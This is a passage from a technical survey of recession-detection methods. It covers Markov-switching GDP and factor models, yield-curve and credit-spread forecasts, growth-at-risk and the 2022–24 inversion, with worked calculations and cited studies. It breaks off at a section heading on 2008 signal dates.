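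The rest of the delay comes from the method itself. If an expansion ends and growth is exactly −1.2%, the recession average, every quarter, the filter raises the probability of recession from the same 2.3% to 23% after one quarter, 53% after two and 76% after three. A forecaster could get a faster answer by assuming that growth is less noisy, but would get more false alarms. With a standard deviation of 2 points, which is closer to the calmer period after the mid-1980s, the October 2008 figures give a 77% chance of recession in the third quarter. But the same setting also gives 70% for 2007Q1, when reported growth was 0.1% and the expansion continued for three more quarters.

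### Smoothing and the published index

Later data also improve the estimate for an earlier quarter. A deep fall this quarter makes it likely that the economy is in recession now, and since recessions persist, it may well have been in one last quarter too. A smoothed probability includes this later evidence. With one extra quarter, the odds of recession in quarter t are the filtered odds multiplied by

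[0.78f_R(yₜ₊₁) + 0.22f_E(yₜ₊₁)] / [0.05f_R(yₜ₊₁) + 0.95f_E(yₜ₊₁)]

The top line is the probability of the next figure if the economy was in recession in quarter t, and the bottom line is its probability if the economy was expanding.

Chauvet and Hamilton recommended this one-quarter wait, which brings new evidence and gives the BEA time to revise the original figure. The index therefore always describes the quarter before the latest one. The value published in January 2009 describes 2008Q3, so it should be compared with the smoothed probability for that quarter, not the filtered 86% for 2008Q4.

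The next table compares the published index with two recalculations. The first uses parameters based on the NBER's dates, as in the example above, and the second uses parameters estimated from GDP alone for 1947 to 2004.

| Probability of recession, % | NBER-based parameters | Parameters from GDP alone | Published index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008Q2, as of October 2008 | 24 | 43 | 46.9 |
| 2008Q3, as of January 2009 | 77 | 85 | 88.4 |

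The October value comes from Hamilton's 2010 paper. Econbrowser's post at the time, *Real GDP fell slightly in 2008:Q3* (2008), gives 46.1% and says that "you could easily call it either way".

The two sets of parameters are almost the same, yet they give index readings of 24% and 43% for October. The estimates from GDP alone imply milder recessions on average and a higher chance that an expansion ends, 8% a quarter instead of 5%, so moderately weak growth raises the index more. Hamilton re-estimated the parameters with every release, which probably explains most of the small remaining gap. The two sets give closer readings when the evidence is strong. A reading near the middle of the range therefore depends heavily on parameters that nobody knows precisely.

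Chauvet and Hamilton declare a recession when the index rises above 65% and declare it over when the index falls below 35%. The website uses 67% and 33%. The gap between the thresholds prevents small movements around 50% from changing the call every few months. In October 2008 the index was below 50%, so a single threshold at 50% would not have signalled a recession either.

A separate rule sets the starting date. On the day of the call, the forecaster recalculates the probabilities for all past quarters with the latest data and dates the recession from the first quarter of the most recent run above 50%. According to Econbrowser's *Oh yes it's a recession all right* (2009), these probabilities were 31% for 2007Q3, 61% for 2007Q4, 69% for 2008Q1 and 74% for 2008Q2. The starting date was therefore 2007Q4, the quarter of the NBER's peak. With the NBER-based parameters, the probability does not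 pass 50% until 2008Q2, which would put the start two quarters later.

For the five recessions from 1980 to 2007–09, the index's calls came between seven months before the NBER's announcement and three months after it. All but the last were simulated later, using the data as they stood at the time. The earliest call, in November 1979, is not a clear success, because it came two months before the NBER's date for the peak and placed the start of the recession in the second quarter of 1979.

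Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, use GDP without modelling regimes. They average recent GDP, compare the average with its recent peak and signal a recession when the drop passes a threshold. Their chosen pair of rules signals a recession 3.0 months after its onset on average, with no false alarms between 1947 and 2021. That is much faster than the Chauvet–Hamilton index. However, they searched nearly 11 million combinations of indicators and thresholds and found 137,457 that classified the same 12 recessions perfectly. With so many candidates and so few recessions, some rules will look fast by luck. They report that the method remained broadly robust when they chose rules on shorter samples. Their test on 2022–2025 contains no recession, so it can only check for false alarms.

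### Several monthly indicators and one common factor

GDP is published only once a quarter, so a model that uses several monthly series can get evidence sooner. In 1989, Stock and Watson summarised four such series in a single unobserved factor, but their model was linear. In 1996, Diebold and Rudebusch proposed letting the factor's average growth switch between regimes. Chauvet published a model of this kind in 1998, as did Kim and Nelson in *Business Cycle Turning Points, a New Coincident Index*.

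The basic equations of a Markov-switching dynamic factor model are

cₜ = α(regime) + φcₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

yᵢₜ = λᵢcₜ + vᵢₜ

vᵢₜ = θᵢvᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + εᵢₜ

Here cₜ is the growth of the common factor in month t. The constant α in its equation is lower in recessions than in expansions, and the regime changes with fixed probabilities, as in the GDP model. The growth of indicator i, yᵢₜ, has a part that comes from the factor and a part vᵢₜ specific to that indicator. The coefficient λᵢ measures how strongly the indicator responds to the factor. A strike in one industry might lower industrial production through v, but a recession lowers all the indicators through c.

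Kim and Nelson estimated a slightly more complex version on US data from January 1960 to January 1995, using four of the series that the NBER's committee follows.

| Monthly growth of | Effect of a one-unit rise in the factor, percentage points | Standard deviation of the indicator's own shock |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Personal income less transfers | 0.21 | 0.56 |
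| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Payroll employment | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Employment responds least to the factor, but it has little noise of its own, so a small drop in payrolls is more informative than a larger drop in sales. The employment equation also includes the factor's values in the previous three months, because firms tend to adjust their payrolls late.

In these estimates, the factor's mean differs between the two regimes by 2.1 standard deviations of its monthly shock. The corresponding figure for quarterly GDP is 5.7/3.4, or 1.7. A forecaster who could observe the factor exactly would therefore learn more from the first month of a recession than from a whole quarter of GDP. In practice, the gain is smaller because the forecaster has to estimate the factor from four noisy series.

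The model is harder to estimate than the GDP version. The Kalman filter could recover the factor if the regimes were known, but each month has two possible regimes, so the number of possible histories doubles every month, reaching around 2⁴⁰⁰ in Kim and Nelson's sample of about 400 months. Chauvet's early work used an approximation that keeps the calculation manageable. Kim and Nelson used Gibbs sampling, a simulation method that draws the unknowns in turn. Each cycle draws a path for the factor given the current regimes and parameters, then new regimes given that factor, then new parameters given both. Kim and Nelson ran 10,000 cycles and discarded the first 2,000. A month's recession probability is the share of the remaining draws in which that month is in the recession regime.

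The resulting probabilities matched the NBER's recession dates closely. To see why, Kim and Nelson changed one part of the model at a time. A switching model of industrial production alone matched the dates much less well, but weakening the prior assumptions about how long regimes last barely changed the probabilities. They concluded that the movement the four series have in common explains the model's success. The evidence supports that conclusion for dating past recessions, but all of these probabilities use the full sample of revised data, which makes recessions much easier to identify than they were at the time.

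Using several indicators can also make a model's estimates too certain. If four series each make recession 2.9 times as likely and their errors are independent, together they make it about 70 times as likely. The factor model allows for a shock that hits all four series without a change of regime, so it gives less weight to agreement among them. Hamilton and Michael Owyang's model of employment in 48 states had no such allowance and treated everything the states had in common as the effect of recessions. In early 2008 it showed with virtual certainty that a national recession had begun in 2007Q2. Hamilton publicised the result, which proved broadly right, but says he would not trust the model in future because the certainty came from a clearly implausible assumption of independence.

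Monthly probabilities can also change sharply. The economist Jeremy Piger published results from a four-indicator model that put the chance of recession at 99% for September 2008 and 16% for October, after industrial production and income had briefly grown. Later data showed that the recession was still under way. Chauvet and Piger's rule requires three consecutive monthly probabilities above 80%, which protects against false alarms but delays the call. In early December 2008, while the GDP index was still inconclusive, Piger's and Chauvet's separate monthly indexes were both at 99%, according to Econbrowser's *It's official* (2008).

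### From the monthly factor to GDP growth

The factor can also help to forecast GDP. Doz, Ferrara and Pionnier (2025), in *Switching Macroeconomic Growth and Volatility*, add quarterly GDP to the four monthly indicators. A quarter's growth compares average output over three months with average output over the three months before, so it depends on monthly growth in five months. If t is the last month of the quarter, the factor's contribution is

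⅓cₜ + ⅔cₜ₋₁ + cₜ₋₂ + ⅔cₜ₋₃ + ⅓cₜ₋₄

The remaining parts of GDP growth are a trend and noise that affects GDP alone.

These weights help explain why GDP is slow to show a recession. Suppose monthly growth is 0.3% until December and −0.3% from January. Quarterly growth is then −0.3% in the first quarter and does not reach the full rate of −0.9% until the second. If the change comes in March instead, first-quarter growth is still 0.7%, only slightly below the normal 0.9%. The monthly series fall immediately in both cases.

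To forecast, the model first predicts the probability of recession in each future month. It uses those probabilities to average the two values of α, adds the part of the factor's growth that carries over from the month before, and applies the five weights. The forecast therefore falls as soon as the monthly indicators suggest that a recession is likely, even if the latest GDP figure is strong. At longer horizons, the regime probabilities return to their long-run values and the forecast returns to average growth, as in the GDP-only model.

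### Few recessions and changing parameters

The most basic objection is that the data contain few recessions, which leaves estimates of how the economy behaves in them uncertain. The GDP model's recession average is based on 45 quarters from a much smaller number of separate recessions. Doz and colleagues estimated a standard switching factor model on data from 1970 to 2019, which include seven recessions. The 95% range for the factor's constant was 0.01 to 0.05 in expansions and −0.76 to −0.33 in recessions, so the recession range was about ten times as wide.

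More data from recessions would help, but they arrive only when there is another recession. Bayesian estimation partly addresses this shortage by including the uncertainty in the forecast. When a recession is likely, the model gives a wider range of possible growth rates, with most of the widening on the low side. The forecast then reflects more accurately what the forecaster knows, but this doesn't make the recession easier to detect.

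The model also simplifies by fixing the probabilities of changing regime. When Kim and Nelson let these probabilities depend on how long a regime had lasted, they found strong evidence that recessions become more likely to end the longer they last, but no robust evidence of this for expansions. A model with fixed probabilities will therefore tend to detect the end of a long recession late, but the result gives little reason to change how the model detects the start of a recession.

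The economy also changes over time. GDP growth became steadier after 1984, and employment recovered much more slowly after the 2001 recession than after earlier ones. Hamilton's response is to keep the model simple. Chauvet and Hamilton found that refinements for such changes can improve the inference, but that simpler versions performed very well historically and may be more robust to future recessions of an unknown kind. Hamilton was similarly cautious about his own model of the unemployment rate, which had three regimes (normal growth, mild recession and severe recession). By early September 2008 it gave a 95% probability that a recession had started, but he still would not use it for automatic announcements, because demographic changes alter how unemployment behaves over the business cycle. The GDP index was more robust in this respect, but it identified the recession almost five months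 later.

Averaging many models is a compromise between relying on one simple model and relying on one complicated one. Guérin and Leiva-Leon combined 50 switching models, each using national data and the employment figures for one US state. The usual method gives more weight to models that fit the data well, but a model can fit monthly growth well and still be poor at identifying recessions. They therefore also scored each model with

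QPS = (2/T) × Σ(Pₜ − NBERₜ)²

where T is the number of periods, Pₜ is the model's recession probability and NBERₜ is 1 in a recession and 0 otherwise. A perfect model scores 0 and the worst possible score is 2. The weight is proportional to 1/QPS, so halving the score doubles a model's weight if everything else is equal.

Weights that included this score usually gave better results than weights based on fit alone, especially on data the models had not seen. Letting the weights change over time gave the best results. The combined forecasts also beat the recession probabilities from the Survey of Professional Forecasters at short horizons. But the score depends on the NBER's dates, which are published months after the event, so the weights cannot reflect how well each model is doing at the start of a new recession.

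### Recessions of different depths

A model with a single average growth rate for recessions treats the mild downturn of 2001 and the collapse of 2008 as draws from the same distribution. If deep recessions pull that average down, a mild one may look more like a period of slow growth during an expansion.

Doz and colleagues address this with two separate hidden regimes. One determines whether the economy is in expansion or recession, and the other determines whether volatility is high or low. In slightly simplified notation, the factor follows

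cₜ = μ(S, V) + φcₜ₋₁ + σ√(1 + hV) × ηₜ

where S is the business-cycle regime and V is 1 when volatility is high and 0 when it is low. The constant μ depends on both, so the model has two kinds of recession. The estimated constant is −0.25 in a low-volatility recession and −0.77 in a high-volatility one, compared with −0.50 for all recessions in the standard model. When volatility is low, a modest decline is therefore enough to indicate a recession.

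According to the estimates, volatility was high from 1970 to 1984, low until 2007, high again during the recession of 2007–09 and low afterwards until 2019. The model identifies the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 more clearly than the standard version. Both took place in the long calm period, when a model with constant volatility would overestimate the noise.

The model also lets the trend growth rate of GDP change slowly. If trend growth has fallen, a model with a fixed average will forecast too strong a recovery and may also classify permanently slower growth as a recession. Doz and colleagues estimate that US trend growth fell by about one percentage point between 2000 and the early 2010s. In a test using the data available at the time, the model's estimate of trend growth took several years to reflect the fall, because a few weak years could also be the result of a recession.

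They compared four versions of the model by marginal likelihood, a measure of fit that penalises unnecessary complexity. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| Version of the factor model | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|
| Linear | −1978.3 |
| Switching average | −1963.4 |
| Switching average and volatility | −1934.7 |
| Switching average and volatility, with a changing trend | −1937.4 |

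Letting the volatility switch improved the fit about twice as much as letting the average switch. The changing trend made almost no difference to the fit, and Doz and colleagues keep it mainly because it helps explain the weak recovery after 2009.

A better fit to past data does not guarantee earlier detection. Using data as it stood at the time, the model would have called the 2008 recession in October of that year. But these data vintages begin in 2007, so the test covers only one recession, whose course the researchers already knew. Having two volatility regimes also leaves even fewer examples of each kind of recession for estimating the model's averages.

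### The outliers of 2020

In the second quarter of 2020, GDP fell at an annual rate of about a third, which in the GDP model is more than nine standard deviations below the recession average. Such a figure clearly indicates a recession, but including it when re-estimating the parameters can distort them. Maximum likelihood heavily penalises parameters that make any observation extremely improbable, so one extreme quarter can greatly lower the estimated recession average or raise the estimated variance of growth. An ordinary recession would then be hard to tell from an expansion.

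Hamilton considered adding a third regime for that quarter alone, but instead stopped re-estimating the model and has kept its parameters fixed since July 2020. The fixed means are 3.9% for expansions and −1.5% for recessions, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points and continuation probabilities of 0.94 and 0.70. With these values, the index signaled in late July 2020 that a recession had begun in the first quarter, nearly two months after the NBER's announcement. In January 2021 it signaled that the recession had ended in 2020Q2, the same date the NBER later chose.

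Doz and colleagues likewise freeze their parameters in 2019 and let the model assign the pandemic to a high-volatility recession. If the economy changes again, parameters frozen for many years cannot adapt as re-estimated ones can. However, Doz and colleagues found that adding post-pandemic data hardly altered the parameters or the regimes the model had identified for 1970 to 2019.

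## Forecasting a recession from the yield curve and credit spreads

Markov-switching models detect a recession from output, jobs and sales, which weaken only once it has begun. Interest rates can move earlier, because they reflect what investors expect and how hard the central bank is trying to slow the economy. The best-known signal is an inverted yield curve, in which short-term Treasury securities pay more than long-term ones. The curve gave a reasonable warning in early 2007, but most of it had faded by the time the recession began.

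### Why the yield curve might foretell a recession

The yield on a ten-year Treasury bond is roughly the average short-term interest rate that investors expect over the next ten years, plus a term premium, the extra return they want for holding a long bond. Suppose the three-month rate is 5%, investors expect it to average 4.3% over the decade, and the term premium is 0.4 percentage points. The ten-year bond then yields 4.7%, and the term spread is −0.3 points.

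A negative spread therefore usually means that investors expect short-term rates to fall. *The Yield Curve and Predicting Recessions* (Wright, 2006) gives the simplest reason why this might precede a recession. If the central bank has pushed short-term rates well above their expected long-run level, monetary policy is tight, which slows spending over the following quarters. Investors may also foresee a weak economy for some other reason and expect the central bank to cut rates in response.

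The term premium complicates both explanations. If investors accept a lower premium, the curve flattens even though policy is no tighter, and the cheaper long-term borrowing should help growth. Wright also points out that a model with only the spread gives the same recession forecast whether short-term rates rise or long-term yields fall by the same amount, and that economic theory gives no reason to expect the two changes to have the same effect.

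### From a spread to a probability

In the 1990s, Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin popularised the use of a probit to turn the spread into a recession probability. The basic equation is

P(recession) = Φ(a + b × spread)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below z. It is 16% at z = −1, 50% at zero and 84% at 1. The forecaster estimates a and b by maximum likelihood. Because Φ is steepest in the middle, a given change in the spread matters most when the probability is near 50%.

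The probability also depends on how the predicted event is defined. Estrella and Mishkin predicted whether the economy would be in recession in one particular quarter. For four quarters ahead, they estimated a probability of about 25% at a spread of zero. Wright predicted whether any of the next four quarters would be in recession, which is more likely. Econbrowser's *The yield curve and predicting recessions* (2006) lists the probabilities from his spread-only model as 32% at a spread of 1 percentage point, 61% at zero and 85% at −1.

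Wright's preferred model adds the level of the federal funds rate. As Hamilton prints it, the formula is

P = Φ(−2.17 − 0.76 × (ten-year yield − three-month yield) + 0.35 × funds rate)

In this model, an inverted yield curve implies a much higher probability of recession when interest rates are high. With a spread of −0.43 percentage points, the probability is 21% if the federal funds rate is 3%, 50% if it is 5.26% and 83% if it is 8%.

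On data for 1964 to 2005, adding the federal funds rate to the spread-only model raised a standard measure of fit from 0.29 to 0.50. The spread-only model gave nearly even odds of a recession in 1995 and 1998, when none followed, and the larger model gave lower odds. In a pseudo-out-of-sample test from 1980 onwards, the root mean squared error of the four-quarter probabilities fell modestly, from 0.37 to 0.34. Recessions occur in about a fifth of all four-quarter periods, so a forecaster who always predicted 20% would have an error of 0.40.

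In early 2006, when the yield curve was nearly flat, the model using only the spread gave a recession probability above 50%. The model that also included the federal funds rate gave about 20%, no higher than usual. No recession began in the following year, so the second model's forecast was closer that time.

### Wright's formula in 2007 and 2008

The website Political Calculations published readings from the larger model every week from April 2006 to August 2008. Its author explained in a comment on the blog post *Goldilocks is Now "Officially Dead"* (2007) that the site used average rates over the previous quarter. The monthly rates in the Economic Report of the President's *Bond yields and interest rates, 1929–2009* (2010) are enough to check the figures, after converting Treasury bill rates to the same basis as bond yields. For the reading of 4 April 2007, the relevant averages are those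 for January to March:

−2.17 − 0.76 × (4.68 − 5.11) + 0.35 × 5.26 = −2.17 + 0.33 + 1.84 = 0.00

Φ(0) is 50%, which matches the published figure. For the summer of 2008, the calculation is

−2.17 − 0.76 × (4.00 − 1.83) + 0.35 × 2.00 = −2.17 − 1.65 + 0.70 = −3.12

and the probability is about 0.1%. Hamilton's 2010 working paper gives 10% for 20 August 2008, but his own formula does not produce that figure from the rates of that summer, so it is probably a misprint.

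The table adds two dates in between. Its last column shows the Baa credit spread, which the formula does not use.

| Average over | Ten-year yield, % | Three-month yield, % | Funds rate, % | Recession probability, % | Baa credit spread, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2007 | 4.68 | 5.11 | 5.26 | 50 | 1.62 |
| June–August 2007 | 4.92 | 4.72 | 5.18 | 30 | 1.74 |
| October–December 2007 | 4.26 | 3.59 | 4.50 | 13 | 2.25 |
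| June–August 2008 | 4.00 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 0.1 | 3.13 |

The April 2007 reading covered the four quarters up to 2008Q1, and the recession began in the last of them. The model gave a 50% probability, two and a half times the usual rate, nine months before the onset. This was a useful warning but not a firm prediction, and it was the model's highest reading in that period. By the month of the business-cycle peak, the probability was below the historical average, so a forecaster who looked only at the latest figure would have been reassured.

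The signal faded because the Federal Reserve cut short-term rates. Between early 2007 and the summer of 2008, the fall in the three-month yield lowered the number inside Φ by 2.5, and the fall in the funds rate lowered it by another 1.1. Long-term yields also fell, which alone would have raised the probability to 70%. The St. Louis Fed's Monetary Trends (2008) describes the cuts as aggressive and notes that the funds rate, after inflation, had reached −3.5%.

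The formula gives a lower probability of recession when short-term rates are low, whatever the reason for them. In 2008 the Fed was cutting rates because the economy and the financial system were already in trouble. The model also doesn't include whether a recession is under way, so it is of little use for detecting one. A forecaster could add that variable to the probit, but the NBER did not announce that a recession had begun until December 2008.

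The size of the probability was also a poor guide to how severe the recession would be. In September 2007, when the reading had fallen to 29%, the site's author inferred from the low peak of 50% that any recession would probably be very short, but it lasted 18 months. A probit model estimates only the probability that a recession will happen, not its length or depth.

### Why forecasters discounted the curve

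Glenn Rudebusch and John Williams, then both at the San Francisco Fed, found that professional forecasters did worse at predicting recessions than a simple model that used only the yield curve, even though the forecasters could see the curve too. In *Forecasting Recessions: The Puzzle of the Enduring Power of the Yield Curve* (2009), they compared a model of the term spread, estimated only on data available at the time, with the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Since 1968 the survey has asked its panel for the probability that GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four.

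The forecasters predicted declines better than the term spread did for the current quarter, when they could use recent figures on jobs and production. A few quarters ahead, the term spread did better, and the forecasters had almost no ability to predict declines. Rudebusch and Williams called this a puzzle because the evidence for the yield curve had been public for about twenty years, yet the forecasters still seemed to give it too little weight.

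Events in 2006 suggest one reason. Political Calculations' *Reckoning Odds of Recession* (2006) quotes Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, as saying that he would not read the flat curve as a sign of a significant slowdown. He argued that interest rates were low, whereas they had been high when earlier inversions came before recessions. Wright's larger model supported his argument. Hamilton replied that two more quarter-point increases would take the funds rate to 5.25% and probably invert the curve, and that the same model's forecast would then be much more worrying. The Fed made those increases by the summer, and the curve inverted in August.

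Two of Estrella's colleagues at the New York Fed had similar doubts about his model. CFO magazine reported in 2007 that they had just published an article suggesting that the curve did not point to a recession. These doubts were reasonable, because the term premium had fallen. But forecasters can usually find some way the latest inversion differs from earlier ones, and with so few recessions to compare, it is hard to tell which differences matter.

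### The predictor that stayed quiet in 1990

Stock and Watson's leading index shows the risk of adding predictors. It fitted past recessions very well but missed the one of 1990–91. One of its most promising series was the commercial paper spread, the yield on companies' short-term debt minus the yield on Treasury bills. The spread had jumped before every recession in the data used to build the index.

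The spread behaved much as usual before the recession of 1990–91. Stock and Watson later published a second leading index that excluded interest rates and spreads. Its six-month recession probability stayed below 20% throughout 2001, while the original index's reached 35% in October, one month before that year's recession ended. Their index of current conditions did much better. On 3 July, more than four months before the NBER's announcement, it gave a 76% probability that the economy had been in recession in May 2001.

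A good fit to past recessions is weak evidence that a predictor works, because there are few recessions and many possible predictors. Suppose a worthless series has a one-in-three chance of jumping in the year before any given recession. The chance that it does so before five recessions in a row is 1 in 243. But a researcher who examines 200 independent series like this has a 56% chance of finding at least one that jumped before all five.

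Luck may not fully explain why a spread predicts some recessions and misses others. The spread can accurately measure one kind of trouble, such as a shortage of short-term credit, and not change when a recession has another cause. A good fit to past data doesn't distinguish this from luck. The yield curve is more credible than most predictors because it is simple and researchers had proposed it before 1990, but it could fail in the same ways. Wright found no statistically significant change in its relationship with recessions, but he warned that with so few recessions, his tests could miss even a large change.

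### Credit spreads and the excess bond premium

Credit spreads gave a different reading from the yield curve in 2008. Between early 2007 and the summer of 2008, the federal funds rate fell by more than three percentage points, but the average yield on Baa corporate bonds rose from 6.3% to 7.1%. The Fed's cuts made the yield curve look healthy while many companies paid more to borrow.

*Financial Market Perceptions of Recession Risk* (King, Levin and Perli, 2007), a Federal Reserve Board study, found that corporate credit spreads held important information about the chance of a recession one year ahead. Adding a credit spread to the slope of the yield curve also greatly reduced false predictions. The data came from the Great Moderation, which contains only two recessions, so most of the evidence concerns false alarms. One strength of the study is that it predates the crisis, which made the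 usefulness of credit spreads much more obvious.

A credit spread can widen because companies are more likely to default, or because investors demand more compensation for the same risk. Simon Gilchrist and Egon Zakrajšek separated the two in *Credit Spreads and Business Cycle Fluctuations* (2012). They used the market prices of thousands of US corporate bonds to calculate each bond's spread over a Treasury security with matching payments. They then used a regression to predict the spread from the company's estimated default risk and the bond's features, such as its maturity. The excess bond premium is the average difference between the actual and predicted spreads.

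Most of the power of credit spreads to predict economic activity came from this premium. In Gilchrist and Zakrajšek's vector autoregression, after an unexpected rise of about 0.2 percentage points in the premium, GDP fell for five quarters, to about 0.5% below its previous path. They interpret the premium as a measure of how willing financial institutions are to bear risk. When banks and dealers lose capital, they lend less freely even to sound companies, and investment falls.

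That account fits 2007–09 well, but the premium is a residual. If the regression measures default risk badly, the premium will include some of that risk, and investors may be responding to bad news about the economy that the model leaves out. This matters less to a forecaster than to a theorist, because the premium can help predict a recession whether or not it causes one. More seriously, Gilchrist and Zakrajšek's data ran to 2010, so their evidence includes the crisis itself. A forecaster in 2007 had much less reason to rely on the premium, as with the financial frictions added to DSGE models.

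### Growth-at-risk

*Vulnerable Growth* (2019), by Tobias Adrian, Nina Boyarchenko and Domenico Giannone, estimates how financial conditions change the whole range of likely growth rates, whereas the signals discussed so far are used to produce a single probability or a central forecast. The paper uses quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of future growth instead of its average. Economists call the low percentiles growth-at-risk.

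For percentile τ, the method chooses a, b and c in

Qτ(growth over the next h quarters) = a + b × current growth + c × financial conditions

so as to minimise a lopsided penalty. If actual growth is above the line by u points, the penalty is τ × u. If it is below by u points, the penalty is (1 − τ) × u. For the 5th percentile, a one-point miss costs 0.05 when growth is higher than the line and 0.95 when it is lower. Overpredicting is 19 times as costly, so the line settles at a level that growth falls below only about 5% of the time.

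Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone measured financial conditions with a Chicago Fed index that combines about a hundred series on credit, leverage and risk. When conditions tightened, the low percentiles of growth fell sharply, the median fell less and the high percentiles hardly moved. In an invented example, the median falls from 3% to 2% while the 5th percentile falls from −1% to −6%. A forecaster could then forecast modest growth and still warn that a deep recession had become much more likely. An ordinary linear model with a fixed margin of error would lower both figures by the same amount.

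In *When Is Growth at Risk?* (2020), Mikkel Plagborg-Møller, Lucrezia Reichlin, Giovanni Ricco and Thomas Hasenzagl tested whether this kind of warning is reliable, using a large set of economic and financial variables for 13 advanced economies. Their tests included forecasts made with real-time data. They found that the variables had some predictive value for average growth but very little for the rest of the distribution. No variable gave a robust and precise warning of tail risk, and financial variables added little to the information in indicators of real activity.

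Both papers accept that growth prospects worsen when financial conditions tighten. They disagree about whether the risk of a collapse moves separately from expected growth, and whether anyone can measure that in advance. The small sample is a serious problem for the view that they can. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone's US data cover 172 quarters, so only about nine observations should lie below the 5th percentile, and those come from a few recessions. The Chicago Fed also began publishing its financial conditions index only after the 2008 crisis, and the index's weights reflect that crisis. The pattern in Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone's data is good evidence about what happened in past crises, but Plagborg-Møller and colleagues' results are the better guide to how much warning a forecaster should expect.

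### The inversion of 2022–24

The yield curve gave its most conspicuous false alarm after the Federal Reserve raised rates quickly to fight inflation. The three-month yield rose above the ten-year yield in autumn 2022 and stayed there for most of the next two years. On 27 April 2023, Wright's formula gave a 67.0% probability of a recession by the end of April 2024, according to *US Recession Probability Reaches 67%* (2023). The spread-only version would have given nearly 90%. No recession followed. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026) reported an unemployment rate of 4.1% and a positive spread between ten-year and two-year yields.

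About a third of recession forecasts made at 67% should fail, so one failure does not discredit a model. But the curve stayed inverted, and with the rates of spring 2024 the formula gives a probability of about 70% for the following year as well. If both probabilities were right and the two years were independent, the chance of avoiding a recession in both would be about 10%. The absence of a recession in both years is therefore fairly strong evidence that the formula's probabilities were too high, though not that the curve has become useless.

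One of several explanations economists have offered is a low term premium, partly the result of the Federal Reserve's large holdings of long-term bonds. In 2006, Wright noted that the yield curves in Britain and Australia had sloped downwards for some time while both economies kept growing. The downward slopes were apparently due to low term premiums and, in Britain, heavy demand from pension funds.

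Another explanation is that investors expected rates to fall because inflation would fall. Short-term rates were high in early 2023, but core inflation was close to 5%, so the inflation-adjusted funds rate was near zero. By this explanation, policy was less tight than the curve implied. Wright had tested this idea too, and found that over 1964–2005 the inflation-adjusted funds rate added no predictive power to a model that already included the nominal rate. A forecaster who relied on this explanation in 2023 would have had to disregard that result.

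High rates may also have hurt borrowers less than usual. Many households and companies had fixed their borrowing costs when rates were very low in 2020 and 2021, so their interest payments rose slowly. Econbrowser's *Recession Probabilities for June 2025* (2024) tracked this effect by plotting the debt-service ratio, the share of private income spent on interest and repayments. Government deficits and rapid growth in the labour force probably also supported the economy.

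Each of these explanations is plausible, but one episode cannot show how much each contributed. Forecasters also made the term-premium argument in 2006, shortly before a severe recession. Some unemployment-based rules also gave false recession signals in 2023–24.

### Turning indicators into on–off signals

Wright's formula gives every change in the spread some weight, even when the curve is far from inverted. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (Billakanti and Shin, 2025) instead replaces each indicator with a signal that equals 1 when the indicator is unusually weak and 0 otherwise. The idea is that a fall in share prices or hours worked does little to help predict a recession unless it is large.

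Billakanti and Shin took 122 monthly US series and chose one cutoff percentile for all of them, using typical readings in the recessions of 1960–89. A logistic regression, which is closely related to the probit, then combined the resulting signals and their values 3, 6 and 12 months earlier. A penalty on large coefficients limited overfitting. They made forecasts for 1990 to 2024 and compared them with forecasts from the original series, including some from boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision rules.

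The main score rises when a model identifies more recession months with fewer false alarms. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.086, the share of test months that were in recession.

| Model | 3 months ahead | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| On–off signals, all series | 0.718 | 0.370 | 0.398 |
| Original data, logistic regression | 0.501 | 0.286 | 0.170 |
| Original data, boosted trees | 0.584 | 0.338 | 0.351 |
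| On–off signals, ten standard indicators | 0.721 | 0.485 | 0.451 |
| On–off signal, term spread only | 0.264 | 0.334 | 0.384 |

The on-off signals helped most at three months. At six months, a model that first condensed the original data into eight common factors scored 0.408, better than the score in the first row. The term spread alone, measured here against the funds rate, forecast poorly at three months but nearly as well as all 122 series at twelve. This supports the older view that the yield curve gives early warning of a recession, but that forecasters also need other indicators as the recession gets closer.

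At six and twelve months ahead, the main model could rank dangerous months above safe ones, but its probabilities were only about as accurate as a constant forecast. Their mean squared error was 0.049 at three months, 0.082 at six and 0.087 at twelve. Predicting 16% every month, the share of recession months in 1960–89, would have given an error of 0.084. A version that condensed the on–off signals and then used boosted trees reduced the six-month error to 0.063.

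At three months, the model was more accurate than boosted trees on the original data in recessions, but less accurate in expansions. Its mean squared error was 0.222 in recessions, compared with 0.513 for the boosted trees, and 0.031 in expansions, compared with 0.015. The on–off signals made the model predict recessions more readily, which led to some false alarms.

Billakanti and Shin report that their model also gave higher probabilities than the boosted trees just before each of the four recessions in the test. The last recession began with a pandemic, which economic indicators could not have predicted, so the higher probability before it was presumably luck. The researchers re-estimated the model every month with the recession dates up to that point, although the NBER announces those dates months later. A forecaster at the time would have had less data for estimating the model, especially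 in the first months of a recession.

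## Which models signalled the 2008 recession, and when

The recession began in January 2008, and the first public signal of it from a model came on 5 February. The last came on 30 January 2009, two months after the NBER announced that a recession had begun. Hamilton surveyed most of these models in 2010 and separated the results economists had published at the time from those they reconstructed later.

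### Readings at the end of 2007

In late 2007, models built to detect recessions showed little sign of one. The St. Louis Fed's *National Economic Trends* (2007) reported in November that Chauvet and Piger's monthly model had put the probability of recession at around 1% since October 2005. The Joint Economic Committee's *Employment Numbers as Recession Indicators* (2008) reported that Hamilton's GDP index had fallen to 9.5% for 2007Q2.

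Chauvet's monthly model gave a 16.5% probability of recession for October 2007. She and Kevin Hassett used that figure to argue that any recession had almost certainly not begun before November, in an article quoted in *NY Times* (Calculated Risk, 2007). The peak came in December, so they were right and these low readings were not detection errors, but the readings gave no warning either. The closest thing to a public warning was the 50% probability that Wright's yield-curve formula gave in April 2007, which had fallen by the end of the year.

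### The dates of the signals

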